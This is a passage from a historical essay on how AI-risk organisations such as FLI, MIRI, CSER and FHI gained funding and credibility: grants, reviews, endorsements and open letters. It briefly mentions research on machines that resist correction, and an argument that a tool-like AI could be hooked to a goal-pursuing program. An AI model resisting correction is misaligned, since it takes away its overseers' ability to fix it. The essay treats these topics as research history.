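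Musk was worried about AI before the letter. He had warned about it in public in 2014 and was advising CSER by that September. But a donor has to believe both that a problem exists and that money will help. A long list of AI researchers who wanted to work on safety was good evidence that there would be people to fund with $10 million. The conference and the letter probably influenced Musk's belief that money would help, the date of his gift, and his choice of FLI, a volunteer organisation less than a year old, to distribute it.

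The founders of DeepMind were among those who signed the letter, so the company supported the appeal that Musk answered. Yudkowsky's introduction had helped to finance DeepMind, and may therefore have helped safety research a little, though very indirectly.

Siegel's announcement also mentioned FLI's scientific advisory board, but named only two of its members, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi. Stephen Hawking and Morgan Freeman, who were also on the board, were much more famous but less able to reassure AI researchers that the money would go to sensible projects.

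### What the 2015 grants paid for

FLI planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's gift in its first grant round. Almost 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, and FLI chose 37 of them.

FLI's annual report claimed a total of $7.1 million, but its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The grants listed individually in the annual report add up to $6,704,830, so about $6.7 million is the best figure for what FLI recommended. The $7.1 million figure is close to the $7,186,000 that Musk and Open Philanthropy had together made available. The $6.5 million may be what FLI eventually paid, because it released the money one year at a time.

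| Kind of grant | Number | Amount recommended | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | $4,756,023 | 71% |
| Research centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |
| Total | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% |

Many of the research projects would have looked normal in a computer science department. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon received $200,000 to make AI systems explain their decisions. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State received the same amount for systems that detect situations their designers did not foresee. Other teams studied the economic effects of AI, the danger trading programs pose to financial markets, and human control of autonomous weapons.

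FLI also funded researchers who disagreed about method. MIRI received $250,000 for work that included simple models of a machine that doesn't resist correction, and a Cambridge project received $36,750 for software that could reason about itself using formal proofs. The Swiss laboratory IDSIA received $196,650 for nearly the opposite approach. Its researchers argued that such proofs rely on unrealistic assumptions about the world, and they wanted to test a machine's behaviour as it gained experience.

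Nick Bostrom's centre, Russell, Rossi and MIRI's two projects, all close to the institutes, received $2,417,037 between them, or 36% of the total. This doesn't prove favouritism, because few other people had worked on the subject and Russell would have been a strong applicant anywhere. Most of the money went to others, many of them at universities with no earlier tie to the institutes.

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Open Philanthropy added its $1,186,000 partly because FLI had to spend exactly $2 million of Musk's money in each of three years. If FLI had spent half of the first year's money on one-year projects and the rest on three-year projects, it would have committed only $1 million for each later year, leaving $2 million unused. Open Philanthropy's staff paid for some shorter projects and persuaded other applicants to spread their budgets over a longer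 period.

Dario Amodei's influence on these grants is better documented than any other adviser's, but he advised Open Philanthropy rather than one of the institutes. He joined FLI's review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports the staff's impression that none of the ten would have advanced without him.

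The people giving and receiving money also knew one another. Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the round, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. GiveWell itself disclosed these ties, which makes them easier to take into account.

Two years later, Open Philanthropy's staff had mixed views on the results. They thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine more seemed promising enough that they might have funded them directly. Eight grants had gone to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and those people would probably have done similar work anyway. The staff had also become more worried that researchers might describe their existing work as safety research to get a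 grant.

The round may also have helped to bring in government money. An official at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of computer science research, contacted Russell partly because of FLI's open letter. Russell then urged the agency to include wording like FLI's in a call for proposals. This is a fairly clear example of an FLI adviser steering another funder's money towards safety, though the official might have consulted Russell anyway because he co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

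### Do famous advisers attract money?

Funders sometimes valued an institute's connections. When Open Philanthropy explained a later grant to FLI, it said its staff had been impressed at the Puerto Rico conference by FLI's "network", which it listed first, and by FLI's ability to get things done and its values. A famous adviser who gets a busy researcher to attend a meeting may therefore help to raise money without asking for it.

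CSER's experience suggests that eminent advisers did not guarantee funding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the centre, remarked that having famous people does not make a university pay. Despite its advisers, CSER took years to hire its first researchers, while FHI, which apparently had no advisory board, won the largest grant in FLI's round to fund Bostrom's centre.

To separate the effect of a personal connection from that of a donor's existing beliefs, a historian would need to know what the donor believed and gave before meeting anyone from the institute, and what changed afterwards. The historian would also need to compare the donor with similar people who had read the same books but were never introduced. Rich advisers who gave nothing would be just as informative. Hermann Hauser, the technology investor on CSER's first list of advisers, would be a useful case if there were a full public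 record of his giving.

The known dates only partly show whether the networks brought in the money. Thiel gave before he had a title, so the title did not cause his first gift, though an earlier friendship may have. Musk was already convinced of the risk and had a title before he gave, and his gift came just after the conference. Tallinn's beliefs can't be fully separated from the network's influence, because a member of the network seems to have persuaded him in the first place.

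### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Its staff found MIRI's work unusually hard to judge, because MIRI was outside mainstream academia and few people knew the subject. They therefore arranged a review of the research and published a long account of it.

MIRI chose five of its best papers and results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. All five came from its work on highly reliable agent design. Four were about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and the fifth was about programs that reason about programs like themselves.

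Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Amodei, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah) reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The remaining result, on logical induction, was still confidential, so MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and Dewey, who by then worked for Open Philanthropy. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme. The staff and technical advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

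The reviewers thought most of the work was technically difficult but unimpressive. One reviewer made an exception for the paper on self-referential reasoning, and said relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its technical advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if powerful AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots.

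MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was true, the poor reviews were weak evidence against its work, but outsiders also had no practical way to find out whether the work was good, which is a serious problem for anyone asking them for money. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic of the technical advisers. He may have understood the research better, or been more sympathetic because he had worked with MIRI before.

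Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after considering three times that amount per year for two years. Its staff gave several reasons for giving anything. They were unsure of their verdict, they wanted more researchers and more varied ideas in the field, and they thought MIRI deserved some reward for explaining the problem of giving machines human values as early as 2001. They also wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time the review had taken.

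The stated reasons did not include the advisory roles of Russell, Bostrom or Max Tegmark at MIRI. Years of informal conversations with MIRI's staff had earlier contributed to Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI risk, but personal ties didn't guarantee a large grant. Two of the three people behind the grant decision, Beckstead and Dewey, had worked at FHI, and they still cut the sum. The third, Holden Karnofsky, had publicly criticised MIRI's predecessor four years earlier.

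MIRI (2016) announced that even the reduced sum was its largest grant so far. A year later Open Philanthropy renewed the grant at $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. By then MIRI had published its result on logical induction, which may have helped it win the renewal.

### From Thiel to Moskovitz

A few people could largely determine an institute's budget in the early years. Thiel's matching gift supplied up to half the money in the Singularity Institute's 2005–06 fundraising drive. In FLI's grant round, Musk supplied 83% of the available money and Open Philanthropy the rest. FLI received 103 donations in 2015, but only four donors gave $5,000 or more.

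MIRI's donor base that year was broader than its reputation for rich backers might suggest. Its summer fundraiser brought in $631,957 from 263 donors (Soares 2015), an average of about $2,400 each. The total was roughly two-fifths of MIRI's $1.6 million income for the year.

Large donors have since become more important. MIRI has had 4,813 contributors in its history, but its lifetime totals from a few of them are far larger than anything Thiel gave:

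| Donor | Total credited by MIRI, April 2026 | Compared with the Thiel Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15.9 million | 9.8 times as much |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5.4 million | 3.3 times as much |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3.4 million | 2.1 times as much |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1.6 million | About the same |
| Thiel Foundation | $1.6 million | – |

The table leaves out MIRI's anonymous donors. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum ahead of Open Philanthropy, and the list seems to run from largest donor to smallest. Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, also made his fortune in cryptocurrency. MIRI has therefore found large donors well outside the circle of its first advisers, though a shared interest in new technology probably helped.

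In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching funds. More than half of the donors were new. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune also pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $10 million.

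These gifts came to about $16.3 million. Moskovitz gave 61% of it. He, the anonymous donor and the fund together gave 89%, and the 350 or so other donors gave the rest. Without Moskovitz, MIRI would still have passed its $6 million target, but only because the anonymous donor had offered to make up the difference.

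## Whether eminent names won the subject a hearing

Famous advisers may have done more to win attention than to raise money. Around 2010 many people thought the danger from AI sounded silly, and researchers who valued their reputations had a reason to avoid the subject. Huw Price believed that respected names had helped CSER overcome this. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell complained that the Singularity Institute had too few such names, and that its most famous supporters might not agree with it. The two positions are compatible, because Price was concerned with whether people would listen, while Karnofsky was concerned with whether they should be convinced.

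### Price's case for respected advisers

Price hoped that eminent advisers would keep the subject from seeming flaky, and in April 2015 Hebden reported that Price thought the plan was working. He said that attitudes had changed a great deal since the centre began to talk about AI risk, and that the subject was much more mainstream than two years earlier, "partly thanks to CSER".

The best argument for his approach is that editors, officials and busy scientists don't have time to examine every strange warning, so they judge most of them by who is giving them. Former presidents of the Royal Society, such as Martin Rees and Robert May, don't usually support cranks. Their support could get the argument a hearing, though the argument would then have to succeed on its merits. It could also protect less established people. A young researcher whose colleagues laughed at AI risk could reply that Rees,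 the Astronomer Royal, worried about it too. Advisers could help in both ways without knowing much about AI.

Attitudes had changed since Price and Tallinn shared their taxi in 2011. By early 2015, according to Hebden, the founders of DeepMind and of the team behind IBM's Watson had voiced concern about unintended harm from advanced AI. But Price was judging his own centre's success, and there is no sign that CSER's list had persuaded these people. Stephen Hawking risked very little by joining because his reputation was secure, so his name was weak evidence that he had studied the matter carefully.

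### Karnofsky's objection

Karnofsky did not need a famous name to interest him in the subject. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of them. But he did not think the Singularity Institute was a good place to donate.

In February 2011 Karnofsky explained his doubts to Jasen Murray and others at the institute. He said he knew too little about AI to rely on his own intuitions, so he looked at how better-qualified people behaved. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and the ones he knew personally mostly disagreed with them. Many impressive people had spoken at the institute's conferences, but few had endorsed both its mission and its ability to carry it out.

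The staff answered that Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were probably their two most impressive supporters. Tallinn, they said, had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to their ideas. He couldn't find one and became a donor. Karnofsky hadn't known about Tallinn, and said talking to Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind.

Tallinn's failed search for a rebuttal is better evidence than a name on a list, because it gave critics a chance to prove the institute wrong. How much better depends on whom he asked, which the staff did not say. The experts with the strongest objections may also have been too uninterested to explain them.

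The institute was also trying to improve its reputation by publishing in academic journals. Its president, Michael Vassar, wanted to assemble a panel of well-known experts to work out what science knew about subjects such as diet. The staff hoped the panel would show that they were good at making sense of the world, but even if it had, that would have been little evidence that the institute was right about superintelligence.

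### The conversation with Tallinn

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited record of a phone call that May and the emails that followed. Tallinn's testimony was less straightforward than the staff had suggested. He said he knew little about the institute's research output and thought its most important contribution was pointing out the problem. He said that, as a lifelong programmer, he could vouch that its people were very intelligent and immersed in the right questions. He saw a double-digit percentage chance of an AI disaster killing everyone, so he thought doing nothing was much worse than starting too early.

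Tallinn also passed on an endorsement of the kind Karnofsky wanted. He quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI, telling an Oxford conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky even if it was annoying to admit he was right. Looks had relevant expertise, but his remark was not a review of Yudkowsky's research.

Most of the exchange was about the argument itself. Karnofsky's model of a safe machine was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. He thought a very intelligent machine could likewise predict the results of different actions and leave people to choose. Tallinn answered that somebody could connect such a machine to a simple "master" program that repeatedly requested the best next step towards a goal and carried it out. Karnofsky replied that connecting Google Maps to a car was neither easy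 nor tempting to any reasonable person. Companies have since built self-driving cars and connected language models to programs that take actions, so he underestimated the temptation.

Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, had a different doubt. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would probably not apply to whatever actually happened.

Karnofsky still disagreed with the institute afterwards. In comments in *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, he said that he and Tallinn differed mainly over philosophy, such as how to act on very uncertain probabilities, and over how people would use a powerful machine. He saw less disagreement over computer science. If he was right, an endorsement from a famous computer scientist would have settled only part of the dispute.

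### Thiel, Kurzweil and the institute's reply

Karnofsky published his long critique of the institute in May 2012. In the part that a reader reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, he argued that claims with such enormous implications should have attracted more impressive endorsements if the institute had argued them well. People had pointed him to Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he had watched both speak at the institute's conferences and got the impression that they disagreed with its specific views.

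Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which was hard to reconcile with the belief that advanced AI would be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think that safety would come from transparency and strong institutions rather than from a mathematical theory of friendliness. Karnofsky agreed with what he had heard both men say on these points. He suspected that they supported the institute because they liked its conference or ambitious technology in general. His view would have changed somewhat if either man had clearly and publicly endorsed the institute's arguments.

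He was surely right about Kurzweil, who had said for years that people would stay safe by merging with machines. His reading of Thiel is less certain but plausible, since Thiel had promised far more money for research on ageing.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft and conceded that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) admitted that the complaint about endorsements was generally true, despite three "celebrity endorsements" on the institute's new donations page. As far as he knew, the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He was prouder that the leading AI textbook discussed Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro while ignoring machine ethics, an older and much larger academic field.

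The institute had also neglected its existing supporters. Muehlhauser recalled that when he became executive director and phoned the advisers, most were pleased to hear from him and said nobody at the institute had ever asked their advice. If they remembered correctly, the advisory board can't have had much influence before late 2011, even if its members' names helped the institute's image.

Muehlhauser had a better answer to the suggestion that experts were silent because they knew a decisive objection. He quoted Yudkowsky's list of the solutions that various experts found obvious. Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted machines that valued a certain kind of complexity. None of the leading AI developers on the list had settled on Karnofsky's idea of building tools like Google Maps. Their disagreement made it less likely that the experts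 shared one good rebuttal, although the list also confirmed that many of them thought the institute was wrong.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky later described the lack of impressive endorsements as the most important thing he had known about the institute. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explains that he had assumed any important subject has a community of experts, and that if those experts did not support the institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to give.

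Experts' silence is evidence against the institute's argument only if they have thought about the subject, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the argument is equally likely to be right or wrong, and experts who have thought about the subject would stay silent 90% of the time if it is wrong but only 20% of the time if it is right. Their silence then cuts the chance that it is right from 50% to about 18%. If they have never thought about the subject, they are equally likely to stay silent whether it is right or wrong, and the chance stays at 50%.

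Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's topics or afraid of appearing unserious, and did not have concrete reasons for dismissing those topics. He skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014 and expected AI researchers to ignore it or criticise it harshly.

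The book attracted a lot of favourable attention, some of it from public figures. Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms compelling, and no AI researcher he came across used Karnofsky's own argument about tools. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 then convinced him that no strong hidden counterarguments existed.

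Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so he had learned very little from experts' silence. By then he had made AI risk a major priority for the year's grants, as he explained in a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy.

Russell's name mattered in this change of mind, but Karnofsky valued it because Russell was an AI researcher who had agreed with a specific claim, not because he sat on an advisory board. Karnofsky had other reasons too. He had learned about reinforcement learning, a method of training machines through rewards, which made him think agents might be easier to build than tools, and MIRI had become better organised. A list of conversations kept by Open Philanthropy shows that he had been talking to MIRI's staff since at least 2011, so nobody can say how he would have reacted to the same book if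 he had not known them.

### Three things a name can show

Much of the disagreement comes from treating every endorsement as the same kind of evidence. An endorsement can be evidence that a question deserves study, that a particular claim is true, or that an organisation is competent. Almost any thoughtful scientist can help to show that a question deserves study. They can say much about whether a claim is true only if they understand the argument and have looked for mistakes in it, and they can vouch for an organisation only if they have seen its work.

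| Supporter | That the question deserves study | That the claim is true | That the organisation is competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking (CSER) | Good evidence | Weak, because AI was not his field | None at first, because CSER had no research team |
| Thiel (Singularity Institute) | Some | Weak, because he seemed to disagree | Some, because he gave about $250,000 in a year |
| Kurzweil (Singularity Institute) | Some | Evidence against, because he expected safety to come another way | Unclear |
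| Tallinn (Singularity Institute) | Good evidence | Some, because he had looked for a rebuttal | Some on the staff's intelligence, little on their research |
| Russell (MIRI, CSER and FLI) | Good evidence | The strongest of the five | Some, because he agreed to advise all three |

Price mainly needed people to accept that the question deserved study, and Hawking was ideal for that. Karnofsky already accepted it and was asking whether the claims were true and the organisation was competent, so a longer list of famous physicists would not have helped.

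Expertise also had limits, particularly for predicting dates, since no expert in 2012 had seen a superintelligence arrive. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) summarised a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive. The study found little sign that experts predicted any better than other people, but a note on the newsletter now warns that a data error affected the findings, so the comparison is not reliable.

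### The Singularity Summits

The Singularity Summit was the institute's main way of meeting well-known people and appearing alongside them. The institute founded it with Kurzweil and Thiel in 2006, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, and held the first one at Stanford University. About 25 speakers appeared over two days each year. MIRI puts the usual audience at over 800, while the description of the institute that IDSIA circulated before a visit gives about 1,000. Both figures appear to come from the institute, but the Summit was clearly much larger than the institute.

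The Summit attracted eminent speakers, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the psychologists Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman, and Peter Norvig, who wrote the AI textbook with Russell. Norvig spoke in 2007, as did Yudkowsky and Omohundro, whose work was discussed in the next edition of the textbook. The Summit is a likely place for Norvig to have come across their work, though he may have done so elsewhere. Bostrom, David Chalmers and Max Tegmark also spoke at Summits before joining CSER's list of advisers, and Muehlhauser credited the Summit with bringing Chalmers into the subject. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010.

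The Summit was much less effective at explaining the institute's own views. Kurzweil appears in the programme for all seven years and Yudkowsky in only five. Of the 24 sessions MIRI lists for 2011, only Yudkowsky's talk has a title that refers to making AI friendly. Other speakers discussed regenerative medicine, robot swarms and the history of a theorem in statistics. Titles are only a rough guide to what speakers said, but someone could easily have attended the whole weekend without learning that the organisers feared human extinction.

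The press coverage had the same problem. The institute could cite articles in Time, Scientific American, Wired and The New York Times, and MIRI says the Time article was on the front page. But that article was mainly about Kurzweil, and its headline gave 2045 as the year man would become immortal. The Summit therefore drew attention to the singularity, but often in the sense that worried the institute least.

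### Selling the Summit and changing the name

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit. The university, which Kurzweil had helped to found, was a separate Californian organisation that taught people about new technologies. Muehlhauser told supporters of the Singularity Institute that after twelve years spent largely on building a movement, they had accomplished that mission "Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The institute put most of the proceeds into a fund for a team to work on Friendly AI.

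As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing it with the buyer. Respectability mattered more in choosing the new name. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan". It therefore wanted a name as general as those of university laboratories, and counted it an advantage that "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" gave little idea of what the staff did.

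Price and Muehlhauser were responding to the same problem at almost the same time. CSER's founders tried to solve it with eminent advisers, and the Singularity Institute with a plainer name and more technical research. The institute gave up the Summit, its best source of publicity, just over a year before newspapers became much more interested in superintelligence, so the Summit can't have caused that interest directly. But it had introduced several of the people who would soon speak about the danger.

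### The 2014 article

In spring 2014 Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer, to argue that people should not dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They pointed to self-driving cars and Watson's victory on *Jeopardy!*, and expected coming advances to make these look minor. They argued that no law of physics prevents a machine from outperforming a brain, and that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and possibly the last.

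They also compared the world's attitude to AI with hearing from a superior alien civilisation that it would arrive in a few decades, and simply promising to leave the lights on. The comparison makes inaction look foolish, but it treats the arrival of superhuman AI as certain, which many AI researchers doubted.

When The Independent published the article on 1 May, the headline named only Hawking. Russell was the only AI researcher of the four and by far the best qualified to judge the claim, but he was much less famous. The headline is the clearest sign that a celebrated adviser could make a technical argument newsworthy, though readers who trusted the argument because of Hawking were relying on someone much less qualified than Russell to judge it.

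### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The organisers of the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 used eminence differently. They kept journalists out so that AI researchers could talk frankly without risking sensational coverage. Russell and the researchers from DeepMind and other companies were more useful there than actors or physicists. If fear of ridicule had kept AI researchers quiet, as Karnofsky suspected, the Future of Life Institute could best persuade them by showing them respected colleagues who were willing to discuss the danger.

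The open letter that followed was deliberately mild. It said that AI could bring enormous benefits, and recommended research to make it robust and beneficial as well as more capable. The research priorities were attached, but the letter did not mention extinction. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Hawking, Elon Musk and leading AI researchers.

The number of signatures is impressive, but it mostly shows that people thought the question deserved study. Karnofsky had good reason to look for an endorsement of *Superintelligence* in the letter, but it was too broad for him to find a clear one. The letter made work on AI safety respectable without settling the argument about superintelligence, which is probably why so many AI researchers were willing to sign it.

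Newspapers again led with the famous names. The Register put "Hawking and friends" in its headline, although several of the other signatories knew much more about AI. The long list of researchers was probably more important in Musk's decision to donate.

### Advisers, a book or progress in AI

Several things happened within about two years, and any of them might explain why the subject became respectable when it did.

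| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | CSER's founders announce the centre |
| January 2013 | Hawking joins its advisers |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| Spring 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek publish their article |
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* comes out |
| October to December 2014 | Musk and Hawking give their best-known warnings |
| January 2015 | Researchers meet in Puerto Rico, and FLI publishes its letter |

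CSER's list of advisers can't by itself explain when AI risk got a hearing. The list was already full of eminent people in early 2013, but the most dramatic change came more than a year later. What the advisers said in 2014 probably mattered more than the fact that they had joined.

Bostrom's book came out after the newspaper article, so it did not start the change either. But it is the best available comparison of the same ideas under different names. Karnofsky thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been saying for years without much success. Bostrom was an Oxford professor published by a university press, while Yudkowsky had no degree and published mostly online. This suggests that a respectable name helped a great deal. The comparison is imperfect because Karnofsky also found the book clearer and more careful, and it came out when people were more interested in AI.

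Progress in AI is the explanation that best fits the dates. In 2012 a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, and technology companies began competing for people with the same skills. Google's purchase of DeepMind showed that a very rich company would pay for a laboratory that aimed at general intelligence. The 2014 article used recent advances as evidence, and Karnofsky gave the excitement about new methods as one reason for changing his mind.

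Progress in AI doesn't explain why people became worried as well as excited. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, no comparable group of researchers called for work on AI safety. By 2014 there was a developed argument about why capable machines might be dangerous, and well-known people were ready to repeat it. Most plausibly, progress in AI determined the timing, while Bostrom and the advisers influenced how people interpreted it. Price's claim that the change was "partly" thanks to CSER is reasonable, but CSER's part was probably small.

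### Whether celebrities gave the wrong picture

Some critics thought that famous supporters had won attention for the wrong idea. In October 2014 Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon, and in December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, but neither explained how in those remarks. Readers who knew the *Terminator* films could easily imagine conscious robots that hated people, while Russell was worried about machines that competently pursued the wrong objective. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he worried about evil machines no more than about overpopulation on Mars.

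The objection is strongest if the wrong picture did practical harm. A researcher who thinks the concern is about evil robots will dismiss it, and may also dismiss the better argument about badly chosen goals. Officials might prepare for an uprising and neglect duller failures, such as a hospital system that saves money by denying treatment. An eminent physicist who makes a frightening prediction about AI also teaches the public to judge such predictions by the speaker's fame.

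But celebrities didn't invent the killer-robot image. A CNET report on CSER's announcement, listed in the Singularity Institute's newsletter, ran under the headline "Killer robots? Cambridge brains to assess AI risk" on 26 November 2012, more than a month before Hawking joined. People at CSER were aware of the difficulty. Rees told Hebden that he wanted the risks from AI and synthetic biology to become as mainstream as climate change, but with less of the negativity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the centre, wanted people to work together on safe development instead of shouting about whether somebody would destroy the world.

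The famous advisers probably spread a crude version of the argument to many more people, some of whom went on to read a better one. Nobody seems to have measured how many did, or how many researchers the headlines put off.

### From advisers to signatures and official panels

The use of eminent names changed once leading AI researchers began to give warnings themselves. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, signed it. So did Hassabis and Legg, who had spoken at the 2010 Summit, and Amodei, who by then ran Anthropic. Amodei had complained in 2011 that the institute's concepts were vague, so he could sign the statement without having come to accept them.

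These signatures were much better evidence about AI than Hawking's, but they were not proof. The sentence they signed contained no argument or probability. Yann LeCun, who had shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, publicly rejected such fears. When experts of that standing disagree, an outsider can't tell who is right from their reputations. Some of the signatories were also competing to build the technology, and critics suspected them of advertising its power.

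FLI kept using open letters, and what it asked for became more ambitious:

| Statement | Request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| FLI, January 2015 | More research on safe and beneficial AI | More than 8,000 |
| FLI, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | More than 30,000 |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | More than 350 when published |
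| FLI, October 2025 | Ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 100,000 |

The totals are hard to compare, because FLI invited the public to sign while the Center for AI Safety mainly wanted experts and other notable people. The 2025 statement also used celebrity for a new purpose, to suggest that people who agreed on very little else opposed a race to superintelligence. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along with Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Bannon and Prince Harry are not experts in machine learning, so their support is useful evidence about politics but not about whether the danger is real.

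Governments have meanwhile set up their own advisory panels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, has senior advisers and a separate panel chosen by governments and international organisations. The senior advisers include Hinton, Russell and Thomas Dietterich, who had won one of FLI's first grants. They also include Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many predictions about superintelligence. CSER had looked for advisers who would make its concern seem respectable, but Bengio's team also needed people who were likely to object to its drafts.

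## Whether the networks shared one ideology

People in these networks disagreed about when superintelligence would come, how dangerous it would be and what to do about it, but some critics think they shared an ideology. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the fullest case for this in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They argue that seven futurist movements belong together, that the bundle grew out of twentieth-century eugenics, and that it helps to explain why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Defenders of the movements reply that the bundle groups together people who have little in common beyond shared acquaintances.

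### Seven movements in one word

Torres coined the acronym from the movements' initials and explained it to general readers in the June 2023 Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The table gives each movement's central idea and the AI risk institutes that the educational organisation Globaia lists under it in its digest of the paper.

| Movement | Central idea | Institutes listed |
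|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome their biological limits | FHI |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit if free individuals and markets steer the future | None |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will cause a rupture in human history | Singularity Institute / MIRI |
| Cosmism | Uploaded minds and thinking machines will spread through the universe and re-engineer it | None |
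| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Singularity Institute / MIRI |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | None |
| Longtermism | Improving the very distant future matters more than almost anything happening today | Singularity Institute / MIRI, FHI, CSER, FLI |

The rationalists in question are an internet community that grew up around LessWrong, a site Yudkowsky founded in 2009.

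Torres's main evidence is that the same people were active in several of the movements. Bostrom wrote to the extropian mailing list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped to create longtermism. Yudkowsky went from the same list to the Singularity Institute and then LessWrong. Funding also connected the movements, since Thiel, Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin all paid for work at MIRI. Torres compares the movements to suburbs that have spread until nobody can find the borders between them.

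The overlap between the movements depends heavily on two men, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Globaia's digest lists 18 leading figures, 13 of them under only one movement. Without Bostrom and Yudkowsky, Max More still links transhumanism to extropianism, and the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord still link effective altruism to longtermism. No remaining name links those two pairs to each other or to any of the other three movements. The digest simplifies the paper, and its notes include further ties, such as Goertzel's time among the extropians. Still, Bostrom ran FHI and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, so the overlap is much stronger evidence about those two institutes than about CSER or FLI.

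Torres also defines a "TESCREAList" in two ways, as somebody who endorses most or all of the bundle and as anyone with links to more than one of the movements. A historian has to find out what a person thinks to apply the first definition, but a job and a donation could be enough to meet the second. A biologist who worked at CSER and gave to a malaria charity on an effective altruist's advice would meet it even if they had never thought about uploading minds. Globaia's note on the paper is more careful, and says that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views in it.

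### The alleged descent from eugenics

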